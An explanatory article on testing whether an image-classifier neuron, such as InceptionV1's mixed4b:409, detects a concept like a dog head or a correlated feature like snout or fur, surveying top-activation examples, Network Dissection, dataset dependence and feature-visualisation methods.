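# How to test whether a neuron detects a concept or something correlated with it

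## What does it mean to say that a neuron detects a dog head?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and predicts what it shows. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through a series of layers made up of simple computing units called neurons. Researchers often find a neuron that becomes active for one kind of picture, and they call it a curve detector, a wheel detector or a dog-head detector, depending on what those pictures show. The name is a guess about what in the picture activates the neuron. The guess can be wrong even when every picture that activates the neuron fits the name, because things often appear together in photographs. A "dog-head detector" might respond only to the snout, which seldom appears without the rest of the head.

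At a tutorial of the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, presented *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. He showed a neuron labeled 4b:409 and the photographs that activate it, which are pictures of dog heads. He asked how we know that it isn't a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of some special fur that grows only on heads. He answered that the neuron responds to snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement, "something more like a dog head".

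The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. A network trained on it has to make fine distinctions among dogs, so Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, find it unsurprising that InceptionV1 has so many dog-related neurons. The layer mixed4b is the fourth of nine large blocks in the network. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives a rough idea of what the network distinguishes by that depth. One block earlier there is only a vague "mammalian" region, while in mixed4b animals and people are separate.

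A neuron in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each set of weights therefore produces a grid of numbers, one per position, called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer as a cube of these numbers, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each number in the cube is an activation, the amount by which one neuron fires. A unit is one neuron or one channel, treated as a function from an image to a number. For a channel, that number can be the average activation over all positions. The name mixed4b:409 refers to the channel with index 409 in layer mixed4b.

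The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation at one position, though not everything in that region necessarily does. If the field is wide enough to include a whole head, a researcher who crops each photograph to it will see a row of heads, even if only the snout in the middle changes the activation. This is why Olah's first alternative is plausible.

Researchers usually start with two kinds of image to answer such questions. Dataset examples are real images from a collection such as ImageNet, chosen by how strongly they activate the unit, and are usually the ones that activate it most. A feature visualisation is an image generated by optimisation to activate the unit strongly.

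### Five rival hypotheses

We write f(x) for the unit's activation on an image x. Olah's two alternatives and others that arise for units of this kind give five hypotheses about f. All five predict a high value for an ordinary photograph of a dog's head.

1. The whole head in its arrangement. The value is high when snout, eyes and fur stand in the positions that make up a head. It falls when the same pieces are all present but out of place.
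2. One part. The value depends on the snout, say, and on nothing else. A snout alone is enough, and a head whose snout is behind a food bowl leaves the unit quiet.
3. A texture. The value depends on a local surface pattern, such as short dense fur, wherever it lies in the receptive field. Cutting the picture into pieces and shuffling them would change little, and a rug with the right pile would do as well as a dog.
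4. A larger context. The value depends on more than the head: a neck below it, a body, a leash, a lawn. The same head on a blank background produces a weak response.
5. An unrelated mixture. The value rises for dog heads and also for something that has no visual connection with them, as if two detectors shared one output.

All of these are plausible, since InceptionV1 seems to contain units of each kind. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* shows units that respond to dog snouts in mixed4d, cat fur in mixed4e, and only dogs on leashes in mixed4c. In mixed4b, the layer that contains unit 409, one unit responds to trees in front of sky and ground. Olah and colleagues also describe mixed4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

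The hypotheses are less distinct than the list suggests. A unit could weight the snout heavily and the eyes lightly, so "one part" and "whole head" are two ends of a scale. Even under the whole-head hypothesis, f receives only pixels, and a good carving of a dog's head might well activate it. A head detector differs from a snout detector because its value depends on a richer property of the image.

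A unit is a concept detector for a label if its activation depends on the thing the label names, and a correlated detector if its activation depends on something else that usually appears with that thing. The same unit can therefore be either, depending on the label. If its activation depends only on snouts, it is a correlated detector for "dog head" and a concept detector for "snout".

The glossary in *Zoom In* has three further terms, which answer a different question. A meaningful feature is one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear, though it may do so noisily or imperfectly. A pure feature responds to only a single latent variable, meaning one underlying fact about the scene. A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated ones. (A unit that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right covers two cases,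 but they are related, so it does not count as polysemantic in the sense that the cat-and-car unit does.)

These definitions separate only one of the five hypotheses from the rest, because only the mixture would make the unit polysemantic. Fur and snouts are both articulable properties, so a unit that detects only head fur is as meaningful and pure as one that detects dog heads. Two researchers can therefore agree that mixed4b:409 is meaningful and still disagree about what it detects. Olah and colleagues noticed this gap. They write that people often have trouble stating their views on the matter because they lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector".

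### Why the label matters

On the photographs researchers are likely to look at, a head detector and a head-fur detector have nearly the same activations. They differ on unfamiliar images, such as a hairless breed, a line drawing or a fur hat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report a mild example in *Feature Visualization*, the unit mixed4a:143. One image optimized to activate the unit suggests that it detects the top of a dog's head. However, it responds mostly to fur texture, and it also activates on a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour, which someone relying on the first label would have had no reason to expect.

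A wrong label for one neuron also leads to errors in any explanation that relies on it. Olah's larger aim was to reverse-engineer a network by working out from its weights how it computes its answers. He compares this to reading a program in which every variable, such as is_dog or is_wheel, has question marks in place of a definition. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units, and it can't be interpreted until one knows what both units stand for. For example, the page introducing Microscope, OpenAI's library of neuron visualisations, describes unit 4c:447 as a car detector built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. If 4b:373 really responded to dark rings of any kind, the weights would be the same, but this account of how the network recognises cars would be false, and so would any prediction based on it about round mirrors under a row of windows.

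The same risk arises when comparing networks. Units in two networks can have highly correlated activations without having learned the same feature. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur-texture detector and a sophisticated dog-body detector could be highly correlated despite being different in important ways.

### The dispute over whether units are meaningful

Training assigns a category to each unit in the final layer, but not to the hidden units between the input and that layer. In 2020 many researchers doubted that hidden units detect objects at all. According to Olah and colleagues, some researchers considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, while others believed that past reports of them were mistakes. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah's group believed that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, combination of neurons) is understandable.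 In his slides, Olah gives a more modest count. The group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. A dog-head unit in the middle of the network is outside the layers they understood best.

The best-known evidence on the sceptical side is that image classifiers can rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture point to different objects. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes examples such as a cat's silhouette with an elephant's cracked grey skin and an airplane filled with clock faces. People named the shape almost every time, while four standard classifiers tended to name the texture. According to the Quanta article, texture should be easy for a network to pick up because far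 more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, regardless of where the patches lie. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard input image, the correct category was among the network's five highest-scoring categories 87.6% of the time. The network reached this accuracy even though it cannot represent a head larger than a patch as an arrangement of parts.

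These results matter for interpreting mixed4b:409 because they remove the assumption that a network must have learned what a head looks like to tell dogs apart. But they bear on the unit only indirectly. Brendel and Bethge show that local features suffice for good accuracy, which leaves open whether InceptionV1 also uses larger-scale structure. The experiment with conflicting cues measures only the final output of a whole classifier. A network could have good shape detectors in its middle layers even if its output follows texture when the cues conflict.

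In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture result. They object that the conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" still contains colour and bits of contour. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys global shape, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up local shape too. People kept 76% with the 6 by 6 grid. If single units follow the pattern of the whole network, which is far from certain, then local shape, such as a snout, is a more serious rival explanation for a supposed head detector than fur texture.

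Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, disputes this, arguing that such filters never fully remove a cue. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch to tell squares with a grating from circles with dots, so either cue alone was enough. When the test images paired each shape with the other texture, the predictions followed the texture. The images were 28 pixels wide and the main task had two classes, so the result may not hold for a network trained on a hundred breeds of dog. The accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, holds that most evidence for shape in convolutional networks reflects sensitivity to local fragments of contour. Although their titles suggest a sharper disagreement, neither Kayyam nor Burgert's group finds that standard convolutional networks rely mainly on global shape.

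Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, question whether single units detect objects. They examined a unit in AlexNet, an earlier classifier, that counts as a monarch butterfly detector by a common standard because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show monarchs. But there are 1,241 monarch images in total, and 72 of them do not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the images above it show something else. This is partly because monarchs make up only about one in 580 of the images. Even if only a tenth of the other images passed the threshold, they would far outnumber the monarchs. The monarchs that the unit misses are harder to explain away. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that occur more often in monarchs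 than in other categories, which makes it a correlated detector. They also concede that how selective a unit must be to be called an "object detector" is a matter of terminology.

By October 2026, some of the debate had moved away from single neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for a change of coordinates that separates two functions carried by the same neurons. In vision models, they could separate content (objects, shapes, layout) from style (texture, colour, artistic rendering), even though overlapping sets of neurons carry both. This distinction is close to the one between head and fur, and it allows for a possibility that the 2020 debate tended to overlook, that a single neuron may carry some of each and the two may separate cleanly only across many neurons. But the method separates two broad functions, by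 default in a layer near the output, so it does not show what mixed4b:409 detects.

*Zoom In* had already defined a feature as a direction, meaning any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as the simplest case. Like a neuron, a direction assigns a number to every image, so anyone who names a direction after dog heads has to choose among the same five hypotheses.

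## What do the images that excite a unit most show, and what do they leave open?

The easiest way to form a guess about a unit is to look at the photographs that activate it most. Anyone with the network and a dataset can do this for every unit in a layer in one pass. The procedure has six steps, each guarding against a particular mistake.

1. Run a dataset through the network. An image can't reveal a response to something it doesn't contain, so a large and varied dataset guards against a name that fits only one narrow kind of picture.
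2. Record the unit's activation on every image and at every position. It helps to keep the value from before the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Otherwise an image that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that has no effect on it.
3. Rank the images by activation. This guards against picking out the pictures that suit a favourite idea.
4. Crop each image to the receptive field of the position with the highest activation. This keeps irrelevant background out of the name.
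5. Inspect the top crops and write down every description that fits them all. "Dog head", "snout" and "head fur" may all fit, and a researcher who stops at the first may never test the others.
6. Sample images across the whole range of activation, down to those that leave the unit silent. This guards against taking the most extreme responses for the usual ones. It can also turn up a second kind of picture that activates the unit only moderately.

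### Why twenty pictures may not be enough

The top images can leave open which of two correlated features a unit detects. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs. Of these, 495 show a dog's head with its snout, 5 show a head with the snout hidden, and 5 show a snout with the rest of the head out of the frame. The other 9,495 show neither. A unit that detects heads and a unit that detects snouts would each activate on 500 images. The two hypotheses make different predictions for only ten of the 10,000 images.

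Now suppose that the unit does detect heads and that its activation is the same on all 500. Ranking can't put these images in any order, so the researcher's top twenty amount to a random draw. The only images among the 500 that count against the snout hypothesis are the five heads with hidden snouts. The draw misses all five if each of them falls among the 480 images left over, and the probability of that is

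(480 × 479 × 478 × 477 × 476) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 0.81.

So about four times out of five, the researcher sees twenty complete dog heads and has no evidence against the unit being a snout detector. They would have to look at about 225 of the 500 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deciding image.

Real units respond more strongly to some examples of what they detect than to others, which probably makes the problem worse. If the snout contributes to a head detector's activation, as one would expect, a head with a hidden snout ranks below a complete one. All five deciding images could then rank below the other 495, and the top twenty would include none of them. The top images tend to have every feature that contributes to the activation, and the rival hypotheses make the same prediction for those images.

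Randomly sampling the silent images doesn't help much either. If the unit does detect snouts, the five heads with hidden snouts are somewhere among 9,500 silent images, and twenty random picks would include one of them only about 1% of the time. Using the dataset's existing labels works better. With ImageNet, for example, a researcher can look through all the photographs in the dog categories, starting from the lowest activation. The heads with hidden snouts would then come early in the order. The monarchs that Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit missed are evidence of this sort.

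### Looking further down the ranking

*Curve Detectors*, a study of InceptionV1's curve units, carries out the sixth step in detail for mixed3b:379. Many of the images that activate this unit most are clocks, so someone who looked only at the top row might call it a clock detector. The study also shows random images from each level of activation. The strongest activations come from curves in one particular orientation, and weaker ones from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Before negative values are set to zero, values near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This gradual decline is expected if the unit detects curves, but there is no reason a clock detector's response should weaken as a curve gets flatter. But the study warns that such a display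 can still mislead, because the activation on a crop is a single number that doesn't show which part of the crop produced it.

Nick Cammarata, one of the study's authors, then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He drew a fixed number at random from each band of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The labels matched the activations well, and nearly all the images with high activations were curves.

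However, high activations are rare, because the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Silent and barely active cases are so common that most curves seem to fall among them, according to the hand labels. *Curve Detectors* attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. Even a small error rate among the silent images would produce more false "curves" than there are real ones among the high activations.

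The study therefore weights each level of activation by both its size and its frequency, as a rough measure of how much it matters to the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. Mislabelled images and noise seem unlikely to explain all of the remaining 45%, though a closer analysis did find faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not counted as curves.

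The distribution of a unit's activations can also help decide whether the unit should get a name at all. Even a unit that responds about equally to everything has a top twenty images, and people may well find a theme in them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, screen out such units before naming any concept. They divide the 99th percentile of each unit's activations by the median and keep the unit only if the ratio exceeds 10. A unit with a median of 0.2 would pass if its 99th percentile were 3 (a ratio of 15) and fail if it were 1 (a ratio of 5). They then crop the top 20 images of each remaining unit to the most active region.

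The exact threshold seems to matter little, as values from 4 to 12 gave similar results. Removing the screening made more difference. In a later step, Ji and colleagues generated new images from each proposed name, and the average share of these that strongly activated the unit fell from 86% to 78% without the screening.

A high ratio shows only that a unit is selective, not what it selects for. In the invented example, a head detector and a snout detector have the same distribution of activations, 500 high values and 9,500 zeros, so no statistic computed from the distribution alone could distinguish them.

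### Naming a unit by its overlap with annotated concepts

Inspecting crops by eye is slow, and the name a unit gets depends on who is looking. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the observer with Broden, a dataset in which people had already labelled the concepts. It combines several existing collections and covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, but textures and scenes have only one label for the whole image.

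The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept. For unit k, it first finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks all the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask M_k(x) for each image x. The annotators' outline of concept c in the same image gives a second mask, L_c(x). The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

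IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images that have labels of the same category as c. The score is 1 if the two masks always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, they keep only the concept with the highest score.

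Because the method works with pixels, it can separate some hypotheses that whole images can't. If a unit's mask covers exactly the snout in every picture, and the snout takes up a quarter of the head, the unit's IoU is 1 for "snout" and 0.25 for "head". The unit gets the right name if Broden has outlines of snouts, but if it only has outlines of heads, the unit is labelled a head detector with a score six times the cut-off. Outlines also do little to show whether a unit detects a head or the fur that covers it, since the two occupy nearly the same pixels.

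Typical scores are well below those in this idealised case. On Bau and colleagues' project page, two dog units in a ResNet have scores of 0.216 and 0.193, and the highest of the ten ResNet units shown has 0.293. Scores are low partly because of the threshold. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. So a low score alone doesn't mean the name is wrong, but with a score of 0.05, another name could fit much better.

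To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which people had already agreed on a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some of the human and automatic names disagreed about whether a unit detected an object or a visual pattern that tends to appear with it. One unit was "windows" to people but "chequered", a texture, to the automatic method, and another was "horizontal lines" to people but "crosswalk" to the automatic method.

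Olah's group found a similar case in InceptionV1 when they sorted the units of the early layers into families and compared their own descriptions with the concepts that correlated best with each unit. Unit mixed3b:372 correlated best with "cat", but it seemed to them to detect whiskers pointing left. In the terms used above, it would be a correlated detector for "cat" and a concept detector for "left-facing whiskers". They found many such units in the same layer. Curve, boundary and eye detectors correlated weakly with objects that a layer so close to the input probably couldn't detect.

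Broden could not have supplied the better name for the whiskers unit. Bau and colleagues merged labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top", so Broden has no separate concept for whiskers that point one way. They acknowledge that a unit won't score well if it matches a concept missing from Broden. For the whiskers unit, though, the missing concept led to a plausible wrong name, which is harder to notice than no name at all.

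### The same unit on a different dataset

If a unit's name depends on which concepts the dataset contains, changing the dataset should change the name. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) by applying Network Dissection to a scene classifier with two different parts of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled with both parts, 60 received very different names. Units 239 and 185 were labelled "pool table" and "chair" with ADE20k, a collection of scenes, but both were labelled "horse" with Pascal, which contains many more animals.

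Ramaswamy and colleagues think differences in what the datasets show are a more likely explanation for these units than polysemanticity, with each dataset bringing out one half of a mixture. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They also report that the name from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 in the other. They recommend using images that resemble those on which the network was trained. This is easier for InceptionV1 than for most networks, since ImageNet is available for finding its dataset examples.

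The best-known demonstration of the problem is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most in four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and a set from online novels.

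The top sentences for neuron 221 from the Quora set were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have justified a confident name for the neuron, but the three names have nothing in common.

Neuron 221 was not exceptional. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top sentences or randomly chosen ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. When random directions replaced single neurons, both people found a pattern in 82% of the sets. So, at least in this model, a clear theme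 in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is special compared with a random direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations, and the first two work together:

- Each collection covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from the 768 numbers which collection a sentence came from, so the top sentences in different collections come from different regions of the space.
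- BERT places similar sentences close together. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and they resemble one another whether or not the direction stands for what they share.
- People see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets, while another found more patterns than there were sets.

They also checked whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all places in the top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. However, the illusion persisted when they removed these sentences. Within a single collection, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs they examined, but this held in all four collections for only 1.9%.

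It is less clear how far this applies to image networks. In a comparable test on AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found that random directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah's group say that, in their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. Image units therefore appear to deserve their labels more than BERT's neurons do, although the tests differ, since Bau's used overlap scores and Bolukbasi's used human judgement of the top ten examples. However, the first two explanations don't depend on text. A dataset of pets contains few rugs and fur hats, so even a pure fur detector's top images would show animals. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which takes little effort with images too.

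### Units that respond to an absence

More datasets won't help if a concept has to be missing from an image for the unit to respond strongly. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence. A unit encodes a concept's absence in the context of a given image if adding the concept to that image lowers the unit's activation.

A network can use two weights to make a unit that responds to one feature only when another is absent. Suppose one unit in the previous layer detects collie snouts and another detects the snouts of a different breed. If the next unit has a positive weight from the first and a negative weight from the second, it is active when a collie snout is present and the other snout is not. Its top images all show collies. The other breed is missing from all of them, but so are bicycles and teapots, and you can't tell from the images which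 of these absences matters.

Hesse and colleagues therefore look at the patches with the lowest activation before negative values are set to zero. To test whether these patches suppress a unit, they took the 100 images that most activate each channel in the last layer before the classifier's output, and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with a random patch and to 0.03 with a least activating one. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.18 and −0.24, respectively.

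The comparison with random patches shows that the drop isn't caused only by an odd square in the corner. The patches had the lowest activations on their own, but that didn't guarantee the drop, because the rest of each photograph still contained whatever activates the channel.

Annotated concepts don't solve this problem by themselves. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to give units names that can include "not", as in "this concept but not that one". When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the negated concepts, the activation fell no further than with random patches. In Mu and Andreas's method, "not" means only that the unit's mask and the concept don't overlap in the dataset. The concept may suppress the unit or have no effect on it.

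Hesse and colleagues give examples, similar to mixed4b:409, of how networks use the absence of features. In ResNet-50, a channel that matters for recognising Border collies is excited by features of that breed and suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another large long-haired dog. They found the same pattern in other channels and suggest that it helps the network distinguish between similar categories. They present these cases as illustrations and have not fully traced the mechanism. But InceptionV1 also has to tell many breeds apart, so a "dog-head detector" in it might well respond to some dog heads and be suppressed by others. Its top images would look the same whether or not this suppression occurred.

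## What does an image built to excite the unit add?

A photograph of a dog's head usually also includes a neck, a body and some grass, so its rank by activation doesn't show which of these excited the unit. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by starting from an image that shows nothing and changing it only in ways that raise the activation.

### Climbing the gradient

A trained network's weights stay fixed, so a unit's activation f(x) depends only on the image x. For InceptionV1, x is a list of 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Because the network is differentiable, one can calculate how quickly f would change if any of these numbers rose slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient, ∇f(x). Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, whereas feature visualisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels:

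1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Compute the unit's activation and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a small step uphill, x ← x + η∇f(x), where η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the activation stops rising.

Suppose an image had only two pixels and the unit computed f = 3x₁ − x₂. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 1. The gradient is (3, −1), so a step with η = 0.1 brightens the first pixel to 0.8 and darkens the second to 0.4, and the activation rises to 2. A real unit's gradient changes as the image changes, so the procedure needs many small steps. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

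*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the procedure finds only a local maximum. No small change to the image would excite the unit more, but a very different image might.

The user also has to choose what to maximise. If a_{p,k}(x) is the activation of channel k at position p, the neuron objective is a_{p,k}(x) at one chosen position, and the channel objective is the sum Σ_p a_{p,k}(x) over all positions. Olah's group mostly used the channel objective. In the earliest layers, where receptive fields are small, it tiles the image with the same pattern. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* suggests that the neuron objective often helps from mixed4c onwards, where the patterns are more complex.

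The choice between the channel and neuron objectives probably matters for a supposed head detector. The channel objective rewards many copies packed together, so neighbouring snouts can share an eye and the arrangement becomes hard to read. The neuron objective has only one receptive field to fill, which makes it easier to see whether two eyes sit above a snout.

The same procedure can be run to minimize the unit's activation instead of maximizing it. The resulting image can help identify concepts whose absence the unit encodes, which the top photographs can't reveal.

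### Why the picture is evidence about causes

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with those causes. Suppose a unit detects only dog snouts. The photographs that activate it most still show eyes, because dogs have eyes. In an optimised image, the pixels where the eyes would go have no effect on the activation, so their gradient is zero and they remain noise. If the finished image does show eyes, a leash or a lawn, it is because adding them raised the activation.

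When the argument works, it shows that the features in the image are together sufficient to drive the unit, but not that any of them is necessary. Suppose a snout adds 0.8 to a unit's activation and a pair of eyes adds 0.2. The optimised image may show both clearly and suggest that the unit detects heads, but a snout alone would produce 80% of the response. The image doesn't show how much each part contributes, or which other images would excite the unit just as well.

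Showing that an image's features are sufficient to excite a unit also doesn't show that the same features drive it in ordinary photographs, since optimised images can push activations far outside their usual range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity from images. The images they optimised for a face-selective region produced about four times as much predicted activity there as a natural photograph of a face. They describe such images as super-stimuli rather than typical examples. Other researchers had already addressed the concern about ordinary images with a sanity check and an impossibility theorem.

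### Why the bare recipe gives noise

The four steps on their own produce an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

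Olah's group don't fully understand where the patterns come from, but they think an important cause is that many networks shrink their grids between layers, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. When the gradient passes back through such a step, it picks up a checkerboard pattern, which the optimisation then adds to the image.

The number of pixels probably matters too. Suppose raising any one of the image's 150,528 numbers by 1 would change the activation by 0.01. Moving every number by 0.01, in whichever direction increases the activation, would then raise it by about 15, although nobody would notice the change to the image. Drawing a snout takes a large, coordinated change, and there are far more ways to make tiny, uncoordinated ones.

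The usual remedy is to add a regulariser R(x), which is large for images of an unwanted kind, and to look for

x* = argmax_x [f(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Some constraints don't appear as a separate term in this formula but have a similar purpose. The remedies fall into three families.

Frequency penalties discourage rapid changes from one pixel to the next. The most common is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

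R(x) = Σ_{i,j} (|x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|)

Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods remove real edges and fine detail along with the noise. This makes it harder to tell whether a unit detects a head or its fur, because short, dense fur consists of fine detail. A heavy penalty could make a fur detector's image look smooth, or leave only the broad shapes that happen to excite it.

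To make the result robust to transformations, the image is shifted, rotated or rescaled at random before each step. A noise pattern that relies on the exact alignment of pixels stops exciting the unit when the image moves, but a shape such as a snout can still excite it. Olah's group shifted images by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and changed their size by up to 5%. *SALVE* (2025) still uses random transformations, together with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

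Learned priors constrain the image most strongly. A researcher first trains a model of real images, such as a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. The optimisation then adjusts z to maximise the unit's activation, f(G(z)), so it can only find pictures that G can produce. The resulting visualisations are the most photorealistic, but it may be unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the generator.

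Another way to reduce noise is to optimise the image in different coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths, so the optimiser can adjust the waves instead of the pixels, with the waves scaled so that fine ones have no advantage over broad ones. Olah's group found that this gave better images sooner, but they couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also changes which local maximum the search reaches.

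Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this approach fails on large modern networks, no matter how many random transformations one adds. The resulting images contained much more fine detail than photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave that makes up the image at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phase, which determines where its crests fall. They chose phase because people rely on it more than on strength to recognise objects.

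MACO's prior is weak, since an average over many photographs contains no particular objects, such as dogs or lawns. But it fixes how much detail the image has at every scale, and much of that detail may be irrelevant to a unit that detects one small thing. Fel and colleagues therefore fade out regions where the gradient was small during the optimisation.

### What a stronger prior puts back

*Feature Visualization* places these methods on a spectrum from no constraint, which produces adversarial noise, to the strongest constraint, which amounts to searching the dataset and brings back all its accidental correlations. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but weaken the causal argument, because something can appear in an image without having raised the activation.

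Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this trade-off precise. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as a prior, so even a simple smoothness penalty amounts to an assumption about what images look like. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a model p(x) of natural images and draw samples from

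q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x)),

where β sets the strength of the pull towards high activation. They show that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to the natural images.

That closeness limits how well the samples can distinguish a head detector from a snout detector. In the invented dataset of the previous section, complete dog heads outnumbered lone snouts by 495 to 5. Suppose that p(x) matches these frequencies and that a pure snout detector responds equally to all 500 images. The factor exp(βf(x)) is then the same for each image, so heads still outnumber lone snouts by 99 to 1 in the samples, whatever the value of β. Someone who looked at twenty samples would probably see twenty heads, just as with the top photographs.

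A smoothness penalty errs in the opposite direction, because it favours blank surroundings. An eye appears in the image only if it raises the activation by more than the penalty it incurs. Eyes in a weakly regularised image are therefore good evidence that eyes excite the unit, though their absence is little evidence that they don't. A strong prior can add eyes because it favours whole heads, so their presence doesn't show that they excite the unit. But if the samples keep showing snouts without the rest of the head, despite the prior, the rest of the head probably lowers the activation.

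Zhou and colleagues generated images that excited one feature to nearly the same degree, with activations between 16.1 and 17.7, while increasing the pressure to match a fixed text prompt. The content of the images changed greatly, so something other than the activation must have determined much of what they showed.

### Recent methods and what their priors contribute

Much of the work since 2024 uses stronger priors, because older methods gave poor pictures for large networks.

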